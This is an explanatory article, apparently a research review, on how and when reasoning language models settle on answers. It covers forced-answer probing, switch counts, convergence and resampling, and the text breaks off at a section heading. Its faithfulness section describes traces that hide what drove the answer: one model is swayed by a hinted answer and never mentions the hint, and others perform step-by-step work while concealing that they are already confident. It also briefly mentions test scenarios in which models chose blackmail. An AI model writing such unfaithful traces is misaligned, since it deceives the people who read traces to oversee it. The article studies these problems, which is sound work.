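# When language models settle on an answer before they finish reasoning, and what stopping early costs

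## Reasoning traces and the question of when an answer is settled

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, or reasoning trace, before it answers. Many papers call this trace a chain of thought. On a hard math problem, the trace may run to many pages and the answer may be a single number. The point at which the answer is settled depends on what one measures, and at least five different events could count as settling.

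The model writes in tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. To produce one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything it has written so far. The software that runs the model picks a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the computation starts again. If q is the question and R₁, R₂ and so on are the tokens of the trace, the t-th token is a draw from the distribution

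P(Rₜ | q, R₁, …, Rₜ₋₁).

Because each token is sampled, two runs on the same question can produce different traces. The procedure has no separate stage at which the model fixes its answer. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) adds a term to the formula for an initial hypothesis, which the model samples before the first token and which constrains everything that follows. This term is the paper's own idealisation and may not describe what a given model does. Much of the research on settled answers bears on whether models do something like this.

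A language model passes text through a stack of layers to compute the probabilities for the next token. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Activations do not appear in the text, and they can hold information about an answer before the trace states it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, can record them. For *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) saved the activations from every layer at every token of the responses they used.

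Models learn during training to reason before they answer. OpenAI's *o1*, a catalogue page for one of the company's earlier reasoning models, attributes this to reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this training for an experimental model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each question, the trainers sampled 16 responses, scored them, and made those above the group's average more likely. Responses earned points for a correct final answer and for placing the reasoning between two fixed markers. The text between the markers did not affect the score, so the training rewarded neither a short trace nor a truthful one. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company began with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-sounding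 style, then added a reward for keeping to one language. Choices like these partly explain the chatty first-person tone of such traces, and that tone is weak evidence about the underlying computation.

A reasoning trace ends with an end-of-thinking token, and the answer follows. The model gives this token some probability at every step and can produce it unprompted, but an operator can also insert it by hand. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's family of open-weight models, describes a method in which the operator halts the trace at a length set by the user and adds a sentence saying that time is short, followed by the token. The model then answers from whatever reasoning it has. According to the report, nobody trained the models to answer from unfinished reasoning, and the ability was a by-product of training them to work both with and without a trace. *REChart* (2026), on models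 that edit charts by writing code, uses the same method to enforce a reasoning budget. For its comparison without reasoning, it starts the model directly at the token.

Sometimes a model never produces the token that ends its reasoning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two small Qwen models that reasoned without end on some prompts, so every trace had to be capped at 32,000 tokens.

Longer traces cost more because every token takes computation, and they take more time because the model generates tokens one after another. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, puts the usual length of a trace between a few hundred and tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI bills these tokens at the output rate, although the customer never sees them, and they take up room in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can work with at once. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists a standard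 rate of $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, when the context is short. At that rate, a trace of 10,000 tokens costs 50 cents, not counting the answer. A customer who sets the output limit too low can pay for the reasoning and get no answer.

### Five events in one trace

In an invented example, a model has to say how many times the hour and minute hands of a clock point in the same direction between one midnight and the next, counting the first midnight but not the second. The options are (A) 20, (B) 22, (C) 23 and (D) 24, and the right answer is B. The table follows the model through a ten-sentence trace. The forced answer is the one the model gives when someone cuts the trace after a given sentence and makes it answer at once. The confidence is the probability the model then gives to that answer.

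| Step | Sentence in the trace | Forced answer | Confidence | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no reasoning yet) | D | 0.50 | |
| 1 | I need the number of times the two hands line up in a day. | D | 0.51 | |
| 2 | The minute hand goes round 24 times and the hour hand twice. | D | 0.46 | Answer decodable from activations |
| 3 | But the hour hand moves on while the minute hand is going round. | B | 0.44 | Last switch |
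| 4 | So they meet each time the minute hand gains a full lap. | B | 0.89 | Commitment boundary |
| 5 | The first midnight counts and the second does not. | B | 0.87 | |
| 6 | The minute hand gains 24 − 2 laps, which is 22. | B | 0.97 | First candidate answer |
| 7 | Wait, I should check this by listing the meetings. | B | 0.95 | |
| 8 | Midnight, about 1:05, about 2:11, and so on to about 10:55, then noon. | B | 0.96 | |
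| 9 | That makes eleven in each half of the day. | B | 0.98 | |
| 10 | Eleven twice is 22, so the option is B. | B | 0.99 | End of the trace |

After step 2, an activation probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict the model's final answer from its activations, already picks B. If someone interrupted the model there, it would still answer D. Both can be true because the probe's success means only that the activations contain some pattern that correlates with a final answer of B, and the model may not be using that pattern yet.

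One sentence later the forced answer changes from D to B, and it never changes again. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, locate this last switch by arranging the forced answers from every step in order, as an answer trajectory, and finding the last two adjacent answers that differ.

In the invented trace, the trajectory is D three times and then B eight times, with the switch between steps 2 and 3. All tokens from step 4 onwards are therefore post-decision tokens. Calling them this assumes that a stable forced answer is a decision, which other researchers dispute. The table gives some reason for doubt, because the model's confidence in B is only 0.44 at step 3.

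Confidence rises most at step 4, from 0.44 to 0.89. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) defines the commitment boundary as the single step that most raises the model's confidence in its forced answer. The measure tracks whichever answer is ahead at the time, so the boundary can come before the model's last change of answer. For example, a model could suddenly become confident in D and then shift to B in small steps.

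The number 22 first appears in the text at step 6. Because the model wrote it without being interrupted, it is a candidate answer rather than a forced one. To find candidate answers, *First Try Matters* (2025) has a language model go through the trace line by line and record every value or statement that answers the question or leaves only a trivial step to do, ignoring components of the answer. Under this rule, the 24 in step 2 does not count, even though it matches option D, and the expression "24 − 2" in step 6 would count even without the 22. Under a stricter rule that counted only the option's letter, there would be no candidate answer until step 10.

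Steps 7 to 10 are reflection, the reasoning that follows a candidate answer, and after them the model produces the end-of-thinking token. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes traces of roughly this shape, in which the model defines the problem, works through to an interim answer, goes back over it, and closes with a stage the paper calls the final decision. Step 10 is worded like a final decision, but by then the forced answer had been the same for seven sentences.

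One could thus defend five different steps as the point where this model settled on B, and the events might come in a different order in another trace. If step 2 had continued "so they meet 24 times", the first candidate answer would have been wrong and would have come before the last switch. On an easier question, the forced answer might already be B before the trace begins and never switch. The probe's prediction, the forced answer and the 22 in the text come from three different procedures, so applying a finding about one to the others requires further argument.

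### Whether the answer changes, and whether the account is true

Whether later tokens change the answer is a separate question from whether the trace gives a true account of how the model reached its answer, a property that researchers call faithfulness. The last seven sentences of the invented trace don't change the forced answer, but that alone doesn't mean they are there only for show.

Suppose the argument about laps moved the model to B, and the list in steps 8 and 9 was a real check that would have changed the answer if the count had come out differently. Since the count came out the same, the later tokens didn't change the answer. The trace would still be faithful, because the model really did the check it describes.

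If the question also says that a professor thinks the answer is C, the trace runs as before up to step 6. Then, during the recheck, the model writes that the second midnight should count too, arrives at 23, and ends on C. Without the professor's line, it consistently ends on B. The later tokens did change the answer here, since the forced answer was B at step 6 and C at the end. But the trace is unfaithful because it never mentions the professor's remark, which caused the change. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, illustrates unfaithful reasoning with a hint of this kind. Dalton treats passages that causally affect the answer as more likely, but not certain, to be faithful. That caution is justified, because the sentence about the second midnight affects the answer but leaves out why the model wrote it.

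The two questions overlap when a trace includes claims about the model's own certainty. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model keeps producing what reads as step-by-step work without disclosing that it is already confident, and they count this as a kind of unfaithfulness. Step 7 is a borderline case, since a model that is nearly sure may still have reason to check. If the model had written "I cannot tell whether it is 22 or 24" when its confidence in B was 0.95, the sentence would be false, assuming that confidence in a forced answer fairly measures how sure the model is. Scalena and colleagues caution that their method detects only effects on the forced answer, and that later text that leaves this answer unchanged might still adjust the model's confidence or help with a follow-up question.

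Only the first question matters to whoever pays for the model's output. Early stopping means ending a trace before the model would end it and taking the answer available at that point. Stopping after step 4 would save six sentences, whether or not they accurately reflect the model's reasoning. But it is hard to know at step 4 that the model won't switch answers again.

People who read traces to understand a model also need an answer to the second question. Boppana and colleagues describe the hope that a reader who can follow a model's reasoning might find malicious intentions or flawed logic in it and respond. A reader relying only on the trace with the professor's hint would attribute the wrong answer to a mistake about midnight. Outsiders cannot read the raw traces of many commercial models. OpenAI, for example, provides only a summary. Activation probes also require access to a model's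 internals, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models.

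## Interrupting a model to see its current answer

The forced answers in the clock example are invented, but anyone with an open-weight model can collect real ones. The procedure has five steps:

1. Let the model finish its reasoning, and save the trace.
2. Split the trace into steps, usually sentences.
3. After each step, make a copy of the question and of the trace up to that point. Make one more copy with the question and no reasoning.
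4. Add the end-of-thinking token to each copy, followed by an answer prefix, which is the start of an answer with the content missing ("The answer is", for instance).
5. Let the model continue from there, and record the answer.

A trace with n steps gives n + 1 forced answers, which form the answer trajectory when placed in order. Each answer comes from a separate copy of the trace, so the interruptions don't change the saved trace, and the model's input never includes its earlier forced answers. The last change of answer can be identified only once the whole trajectory is complete.

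The prefix is meant to keep the model from reasoning further. Without one, a model may write several lines of working after the end-of-thinking token, and the recorded answer would then reflect reasoning done after the cut. Datta and colleagues chose prefixes that leave room for little except the answer. For multiple-choice questions, the prefix is `{"answer": "`, so the natural next token is an option letter, and they record the model's score for each letter. For numeric problems, the prefix opens the box in which models conventionally put a final result. They kept only problems whose correct answer is a single token, so one more token completes the answer.

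Dalton uses a looser cue, allows up to 16 tokens for each intermediate answer, and discards any reply in which the model goes back to calculating. This keeps extra reasoning out of the data, but it may also remove the interruptions at which the model had no answer ready. The remaining answers would then look more settled than the model was over the whole trace.

Researchers also differ on where to cut. *Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) cuts at paragraph breaks and just before phrases such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", at no more than 40 places in a trace. In one trace, the small model Qwen3-4B worked on a pie-chart problem whose answer is 107 degrees. After 1,235 tokens the forced answer was 107. It then changed to 106 and back to 107, where it stayed from token 1,573 to the end. Stopping at the first correct answer would have given the right number, even though the model had not yet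 settled on it.

Brown and colleagues call an answer stable when it matches every later forced answer, including the one at the end of the trace, so a wrong answer can be stable. Dalton's test for commitment is stricter, because the answer must be correct at the cut and at every later one. In the traces that Brown and colleagues used for training, judging answers by correctness instead of agreement would have changed the label at only 689 of 40,000 cuts. But they had picked those problems for intermediate difficulty, and the two definitions would give different labels more often on problems that a model usually gets wrong.

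### The early-answering test of 2023

The procedure is older than today's reasoning models. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) called it early answering in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They wanted to detect post-hoc reasoning, which a model produces after its conclusion is certain. They argued that if a model stops updating its answer partway through its reasoning, the rest is probably post-hoc.

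Their main model was a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters and no separate reasoning trace. The researchers had it think step by step in its reply, which took four sentences on average, and then asked in a follow-up message for the single most likely answer. They collected 100 pieces of reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice sets. They cut each piece off after every sentence, and once before the first, and counted how often the model's answer matched the one it gave with the full reasoning.

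The result depended on the task. On three sets of school science questions (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA), reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and the answers the model gave when interrupted rarely matched its final answer until the last two sentences of reasoning. The model already scored 96% on ARC Easy without reasoning, and reasoning didn't change that score, but it raised the AQuA score from 28% to 43%.

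To compare tasks with one number, Lanham and colleagues plotted the share of matching answers against the fraction of the reasoning that the model had received, and measured the area above the curve. An area of zero means that the answer never changed. The area was 0.44 for AQuA and 0.02 for ARC Easy. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, had the second-largest area, 0.26, even though reasoning improved the model's accuracy there by only about one percentage point. So reasoning can change a model's answers without making them much more accurate.

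A second experiment helps rule out the possibility that models might answer strangely just because the text breaks off. The researchers replaced one sentence of the reasoning with a version containing a mistake, let the model write the rest, and then asked for the answer, so the model always had complete reasoning. The ranking of the tasks was almost the same, and the area was somewhat larger for every task.

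For a comparison of model sizes, Lanham and colleagues kept only the cut before the first sentence. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), a later re-examination, writes this shortcut as a formula. For a set D of questions, it is

(1/|D|) Σ 1[answer without reasoning = answer with reasoning],

where the bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Lanham and colleagues justified the shortcut by showing that it predicts the results of the full test well. It ignores everything between the two ends, however, so a model that goes from D to C and back to D counts as never having changed its answer. The reasoning in 2023 was about four sentences long, which left little room for such detours. A trace of several thousand tokens leaves plenty.

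### Counting switches

Datta and colleagues, in their paper of April 2026, followed the whole path on models that write much longer traces. They tested four Qwen3 models, with 4, 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B at medium and high reasoning effort. The questions were of four types:

- 1,000 multiple-choice questions
- 500 problems with a numeric answer
- 1,000 requests for which the model had to write a web search query
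- 1,000 requests for which it had to pick one tool from a list

For the tool requests, the prefix ends where the tool's name goes, and the tools need no further input. For the search requests, the model writes a whole query, so the forced answer is a phrase, and its wording may change without a change in what the model is trying to find.

Let A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ be the forced answers and |Rᵢ| the number of tokens in step i of the trace. The number of switches is

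S = Σ 1[Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₋₁], summed over i = 1, …, n.

The last switch is the latest step at which a new answer appears:

t* = max{ i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₋₁ }, with t* = −1 if the answer never changes.

The tokens after the last switch are those in all later steps:

T = Σ |Rᵢ|, summed over i > t*.

One stray answer near the end of a trace can make T very small. Datta and colleagues therefore also look at transient flips, which are changes that do not last. In the simplest case, the answer at one step differs from the answers on both sides of it, and the number of such flips is

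F = Σ 1[Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₋₁ and Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁], summed over i = 1, …, n − 1.

Hold-for-k smoothing removes short-lived changes by accepting a new answer only after it has appeared k times in a row. The smoothed trajectory starts at B₀ = A₀, and after that

Bᵢ = Aᵢ if the last k forced answers are all the same, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose a model writes ten steps of 50 tokens each, and its forced answers move between options C and D:

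| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | C | C | D | D | D | D | C | D | D | D | D |
| After hold-for-2 smoothing | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |

The raw answers switch three times, at steps 2, 6 and 7, and three steps (150 tokens) follow the last switch. Hold-for-2 smoothing removes the single C at step 6 and the two switches around it. The only remaining switch is at step 3, and seven steps (350 tokens) follow it. The smoothed token count is more than twice the raw one, even though the model's text and answers are the same in both cases.

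The smoothed switch comes at step 3 rather than step 2 because the rule requires D to appear twice. In its summary of the thesis, IIIT (2026), the Indian institute where Datta took a master's degree, describes the filter as causal, meaning that it uses only the answers up to the current step. Smoothing can therefore change T in either direction. It lengthens the stretch after the last switch when it deletes a late flip, and shortens it when it delays a real change.

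Smoothing treats brief changes in the answer as noise, and sometimes they are. If a model gives D a probability of 0.51 and C 0.49, a single unimportant word may reverse the order. But a one-step change could also reflect a real doubt that the next sentence resolves, and the sequence of answers alone cannot distinguish the two cases. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) proposes recording the model's full distribution over final answers after each part of the trace (p₀, p₁ and so on). This record distinguishes a near-tie that reverses from a jump between two confident answers.

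### Results by task

Datta and colleagues give every measure before and after smoothing. The results for Qwen3-4B are below. The percentages in the last two columns are shares of the reasoning tokens.

| Task | Answer changes at least once, raw / smoothed | Switches per trace, raw / smoothed | Tokens after last switch, raw | Tokens after last switch, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 41.4% / 33.0% | 3.59 / 0.61 | 555 (35.7%) | 867 (43.1%) |
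| Numeric | 80.6% / 76.5% | 7.15 / 1.64 | 847 (42.6%) | 1,193 (51.8%) |
| Search query | 46.5% / 37.0% | 0.85 / 0.41 | 148 (64.7%) | 107 (44.7%) |
| Tool choice | 2.3% / 1.2% | 0.21 / 0.02 | 647 (41.3%) | 856 (56.6%) |

Most of the raw switches do not last. Smoothing reduces the average from about seven per trace to fewer than two on numeric problems, and from 3.59 to 0.61 on multiple-choice questions. Before smoothing, 58.6% of the multiple-choice traces have no switches, so the others must average nearly nine each.

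Smoothing increases the number of post-decision tokens except on the search queries. Those traces are only about 240 tokens long, so delaying the switch by even one step removes a good part of the tokens that follow it. The averages before and after smoothing may also cover different traces, because smoothing removes the switch from any trace whose only changes were transient.

In every model, the answer changed much more often on numeric problems than on tool choices. After smoothing, it changed in 62% to 87% of the numeric traces, depending on the model, and in no more than 4% of the tool traces. When a model has to pick a tool, the answer it is forced to give before any reasoning is nearly always its final one. Datta and colleagues found no consistent trend with model size.

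Reasoning effort, in contrast, clearly affected how much GPT-OSS-20B wrote after its numeric answer last changed. At high effort it wrote an average of 1,438 tokens after the last change, or 52% of the reasoning tokens, compared with 467 tokens, or 28%, at medium. The share of traces in which the answer changed was similar, at 85% for high effort and 87% for medium. At least in this model, much of the extra length at high effort seems to come after the forced answer has stopped changing.

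Datta and colleagues estimate that, across all models and tasks, about half of the tokens come after the model last switches its answer. The individual smoothed shares range from 10%, for GPT-OSS-20B writing search queries at medium effort, to 70%, for the largest Qwen3 model on numeric problems.

### What the headline figures average

The paper's best-known numbers are for Qwen3-4B, which changes its answer in only 32% of queries and writes 760 more tokens after the last switch. Both are averages over the four tasks, and no single task is close to both. Readers should expect the answer to change about 76% of the time on numeric problems and about 1% of the time when the model chooses tools. The 32% therefore depends on the mix of tasks in the sample, which contains twice as many tool choices as numeric problems.

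The two averages also seem to weight the tasks differently. The published 32% is close to the 31.3% obtained by weighting the smoothed rates by number of questions, whereas weighting the tasks equally gives 36.9%. The published 760 tokens is close to the 756 obtained with equal weights, whereas weighting by number of questions gives 693.

A larger problem is which traces the 760 covers. The published shares imply that the token averages leave out every trace whose answer never changed. This is an inference from the numbers, and the tool choices give the best test of it. Before smoothing, 97.7% of Qwen3-4B's tool traces had no switch, yet the table puts 41.3% of the tokens after the last switch. There are three ways to handle a trace without a switch:

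- Count none of its tokens. The overall share could then hardly be more than 2.3%, because only 2.3% of the traces contribute anything.
- Count all of its tokens, which is what the formula for T does when t* is −1. The share could then hardly be less than 97.7%.
- Leave the trace out. The share can then take any value, including 41.3%.

Only the third option fits, unless the few traces with a switch were enormously longer than the rest. The multiple-choice results also support it. If 867 tokens are 43.1% of a trace, the trace has about 2,000 tokens, but multiple-choice traces in the paper's stopping experiments averaged 1,283. The difference makes sense if the token averages cover only traces with a switch and those traces are longer than usual. The switch counts in the same row must instead cover all traces, because an average of 0.21 would be impossible if every trace had at least one switch.

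After smoothing, the largest Qwen3 model had no switches on tool choices, so there was nothing to average, but the table still gives 37 tokens. The raw figure is also 37, so the smoothed entry may be a copy of it.

If the inference is right, the 760-token average covers only the roughly one-third of queries in which the answer changed. The tool-choice figure of 856 tokens makes up a quarter of that average and rests on about a dozen traces out of 1,000, but removing it would only lower the average to 722. Leaving out the other two-thirds of queries may even lead readers to underestimate how much text follows the final forced answer, because in those queries the forced answer was the same from the beginning and all the reasoning came after it.

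### Harder questions

Tool choices and short numeric problems are fairly easy, so Datta and colleagues repeated the measurement on three harder benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and AIME 2026 (problems from an American mathematics competition).

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Answer never changes, smoothed | Switches, raw / smoothed | Share of tokens after last switch, raw / smoothed |
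|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.2% | 48.9% | 10.8 / 1.3 | 49.9% / 67.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.1% | 43.8% | 10.9 / 1.5 | 45.7% / 59.8% |
| AIME 2026 | 72.7% | 27.2% | 14.3 / 2.1 | 16.4% / 32.9% |

Datta and colleagues summarise these results as 32% to 67% of tokens coming after the last switch in the model's answer. Without smoothing, the range is 16% to 50%. Smoothing matters most on AIME, where the raw answers switch 14 times on average and smoothing doubles the share of tokens after the last switch. The AIME sample may also contain only 11 problems, because 8 and 3 out of 11 would almost exactly match the reported accuracy of 72.7% and no-switch rate of 27.2%. The rule that numeric answers must be a single token could have excluded most of the competition's problems.

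The results on Humanity's Last Exam show most clearly that a settled answer can be wrong. The model got about one question in twenty right, yet its smoothed answer never changed in nearly half of the traces, and in the others about two-thirds of the tokens came after the last change. When a forced answer stops changing, the model may have solved the problem, or it may have run out of ways to make progress.

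### Convergence after 60% of the steps

An earlier measurement put the settling point somewhat later. In *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, Liu and Wang (2025) cut traces sentence by sentence and looked for the earliest point from which the forced answer agrees with all later ones. They report that on maths tasks, models typically converge after 60% of the reasoning steps. That figure is in the abstract of their June preprint but not in the abstract of the November conference paper, which covers five benchmarks and five open-weight models.

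Liu and Wang's figure is not directly comparable with the "about half" from Datta and colleagues. Liu and Wang count steps, which vary in length, while Datta and colleagues count tokens. Liu and Wang's criterion also doesn't allow for transient flips. In the ten-step example above, it would put convergence at step 7 (70% of the way through), while hold-for-2 smoothing puts the last switch at step 3 (30%).

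Brown and colleagues use the same criterion as Liu and Wang but find that answers settle much earlier. They sampled 500 Qwen3-4B traces on MATH-500, with a limit of 8,192 tokens each, and 87.8% of them reached a correct answer early and kept it at every later cut. In those traces, the stable answer first appeared at a median of 21.1% of the trace's length. Part of the gap from Liu and Wang's 60% may come from differences in models and problems, and part from counting only stable answers that were correct. The spacing of the cuts could also contribute, because with at most 40 cuts in a trace that may run to thousands of tokens, an answer can change and change back between two cuts without the trajectory showing it.

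## Whether a stable forced answer is a decision

The objection to all of these measurements is that they force the model to answer when it would have gone on reasoning, which can create an answer it did not yet have. The end-of-thinking token and the answer prefix leave it no way to reply that it has no answer yet, so a model halfway through setting up an equation still has to give a number. If it gives the same number at the next cut, the answer trajectory looks stable, even though the model may have had no answer at either point.

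The last-switch definition doesn't guard against this, because it gives a result for every trace. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) applies a similar definition to agents that choose between moving up, down, left and right. All 1,276 decisions have a commitment point under it, since any sequence of forced actions ends in a run of identical actions, even if that run contains only one action. A search of the reasoning text found a commitment in only 753 of the decisions. The commitment points in the other 523 may still be real, because a model can settle on a move without writing that it has.

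In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested the objection more directly. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B on three sets of competition maths problems (MATH500, AMC23 and AIME24), with three random seeds, and saved one complete trace per run. They collected forced answers from the saved traces, typically every 64 tokens, and allowed at most 32 tokens for each answer. Their main measurements for this test use 684 traces on 114 problems, 100 of them from MATH500.

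### Two ways of asking

At every cut, Mo and colleagues asked for the answer in two wordings, their own and one from CertaIndex, an existing early-stopping method. The trace up to the cut was identical for both. A model that has settled on an answer, even a wrong one, should give it under either wording.

The two wordings drew different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Over all 46,360 pairs, they were correct almost equally often, differing by 0.9 percentage points, which suggests that neither wording was simply worse. So early in a trace, the forced answer depends heavily on how one asks for it.

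The model may have made progress even if the two wordings produce different answers, because it may be nearly tied between two values, and a small change in wording can then change its answer. Matching answers don't prove that the model has decided, since both wordings may produce the same default, such as 0.

### The first agreement

Before a trace ends, an observer can see only that the forced answer has stayed the same for a while. Mo and colleagues therefore looked for the first point at which three forced answers in a row agreed. They found such a point in 679 of the 684 traces, and in half of these it came within the first tenth of the trace.

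The agreed answer was correct 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the finished traces, so more than half of the traces must have ended on a different answer. Agreement that formed later was more reliable. In the few traces where it first appeared between 40% and 60% of the way through, the agreed answer was correct 77% of the time.

The gap was smaller for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500 alone, at 50.5% against 90.7%. That measurement covers 1,500 traces and excludes forced answers containing words such as "wait" or "but", which removes some of the least settled ones. Even so, in 736 of the traces, three forced answers in a row matched but the answer later changed, and 84% of those traces ended up correct.

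In one of these traces, the model works on a trigonometry problem whose answer is −24/25. Its forced answer was 0 at the first 27 cuts, up to token 1,728 of 3,683. It then gave mostly option letters, although the problem has no options, until it gave −24/25 at each of the last seven cuts. In another trace, the question was what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches. The forced answer was the letter D for more than two-thirds of the trace, and the correct value, 1/8, appeared only at the last cut.

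To see how common such cases are, two annotators independently labelled all 134 traces in an exploratory run where the forced answers had agreed on something wrong:

| Type of wrong agreement | Share | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The model had not converged, and gave an intermediate quantity, a placeholder or a guess | 56.7% | 76 |
| The model had settled on a wrong answer | 24.6% | 33 |
| The answer was a formatting artefact, such as an option letter on a question without options | 18.7% | 25 |

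These shares come from one model on one benchmark, with traces capped at 3,072 tokens. Mo and colleagues point out that they required only a short run of agreement, and that unconverged answers are most common under such a rule. A stricter rule would probably give different shares.

These results are evidence against treating early agreement as a decision. They are weaker evidence against using the last switch, which researchers locate only after the trace has ended. In the trigonometry problem, the last switch comes at about token 3,264, and the long run of zeros doesn't change that. But a default answer can still mislead when it matches the final one. On a question with four options, an arbitrary letter will match about a quarter of the time, and if the model keeps giving that letter, the trajectory will show no switch.

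### Why repeating the question adds little

Agreement is good evidence in self-consistency, a method that has the model solve the same question several times from the beginning and takes the most common answer. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question in 40% of its traces and the right answer in the rest. The chance that five separate traces all give the wrong answer is 0.4⁵, or about 1%.

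Five forced answers from a single trace don't offer this protection. If the model misreads the question in its second sentence, every later cut contains the misreading, and the chance that all five answers are wrong stays close to 40%. As Mo and colleagues put it, agreement then shows that one line of reasoning has kept its answer, rather than that several have reached the same one.

A standard formula from statistics gives a sense of the loss. If n readings all have correlation ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

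n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent readings. With an invented correlation of 0.9, the 27 zeros in the trigonometry problem would be worth about 1.1 independent answers.

Requiring more forced answers in a row to agree makes later changes of answer less common, up to a point. Mo and colleagues forced an answer every 128 tokens, starting after the first 512, and measured how often the trace moved to a different answer after a rule would have stopped it. This happened 60% of the time when the rule needed only one forced answer, 10.6% when it needed 12 in a row to agree, and about 7% when it needed 24 or 30. They also searched 3,520 stopping rules based on agreement and found none that met their requirements for accuracy and savings.

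Shared text plausibly explains the remaining 7%, but there may be other reasons, such as hard problems on which the model finds its mistake late. Mo and colleagues did not experimentally vary how much the forced answers depend on one another, so that part of their explanation rests on argument. Voting across separate traces can also fail, because a mistake that the model makes in most traces will win the vote.

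### Continuing many times from the same point

A more direct test is to let the model finish its reasoning many times from the same partial trace and see whether it keeps reaching the same answer. Let hₖ be the question and the first k steps of the trace. There are then two probabilities for each possible answer a:

- fₖ(a) = P(answer is a | hₖ, reasoning ends now)
- pₖ(a) = P(answer is a | hₖ, reasoning continues)

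The forced answer is usually the answer with the highest fₖ. Researchers estimate pₖ by sampling continuations (resampling) and counting how often each answer results. If a decision means further reasoning won't change the answer, nearly all of pₖ should fall on one answer.

A forced answer may not be a decision, even if it never changes again. The table shows an invented second trace on the clock question, where the right answer is B (22) and the model might also end on C (23) or D (24). At each step, someone forces an answer and samples 100 continuations.

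| Step | What the model has just written | Forced answer | Continuations ending in B | in C | in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The hour hand moves too | D | 52 | 10 | 38 |
| 4 | The hands meet once for every lap gained | B | 54 | 9 | 37 |
| 5 | A plan to check this by listing the meetings | B | 51 | 10 | 39 |
| 6 | The list as far as 5:27 | B | 56 | 8 | 36 |
| 7 | The rest of the list, with eleven meetings before noon | B | 96 | 3 | 1 |
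| 8 | Eleven twice is 22 | B | 99 | 1 | 0 |

The forced answer last switches at step 4, but the continuations barely change there. For the next two steps, almost half of them still end in a wrong answer, usually because the model counts twelve meetings before noon. The outcome is settled at step 7, when the model gets the list right. The answer trajectory can't show this because it follows only the one path the model took.

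In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used both methods on real traces. They chose ten maths problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solves between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. At every sentence they forced an answer 100 times and sampled 100 continuations. They counted the model as converged once more than 98% of the continuations gave the same answer. By that standard, the model would converge at step 8 in the invented trace.

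The two methods identified different sentences as important. Forced answers shifted most at sentences where the model calculates, while the continuations shifted most at sentences where it plans or backtracks. Bogdan and colleagues explain that a plan may make a calculation nearly inevitable, but the forced answer cannot benefit from the calculation until the model has done it.

In one trace, a model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. In sentence 13, it began converting the number to decimal, which eventually led to the right answer, 19. The share of continuations that ended correctly rose sharply at that sentence, but the forced answers did not reflect this rise. Forced answers can therefore settle too late as well as too early.

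Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, deliberately made a model's forced answer differ from the answer it reached by continuing to reason. They took 90 partial traces in which the forced answer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model was correct, and inserted a sentence claiming that the model had made an error and that the answer should be a particular wrong value. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model gave that wrong value 64.4% of the time. When it continued reasoning instead, it ended on the wrong value 5.0% of the time and on the correct answer 93.6% of the time.

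This recovery may have happened partly because the inserted sentence was artificial. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that handwritten insertions had little effect on whether models chose blackmail or whistleblowing in test scenarios, whereas similar sentences that the model itself produced through resampling had much larger effects. A model might therefore recover less easily from a doubt it generates itself than from the one Zhou and colleagues inserted.

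Resampling takes a lot of computation. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so 100 continuations from every sentence would come to roughly 30 million tokens per trace, if the continuations are about as long as the text they replace. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* reduces the computation by sampling 16 continuations every 16 tokens, and places commitment at the point from which one answer keeps at least 80% of the samples until the end. With only 16 samples, however, the estimate of a true 80% share has a standard error of 10 percentage points.

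The test also depends on randomness. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) notes that the test becomes circular if the model always picks its most probable token, because every continuation is then the same. Agreement among continuations also doesn't show that the model already has the answer. If a model reliably multiplies two long numbers correctly, all of its continuations may agree before it has started the multiplication.

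### What stopping would yield

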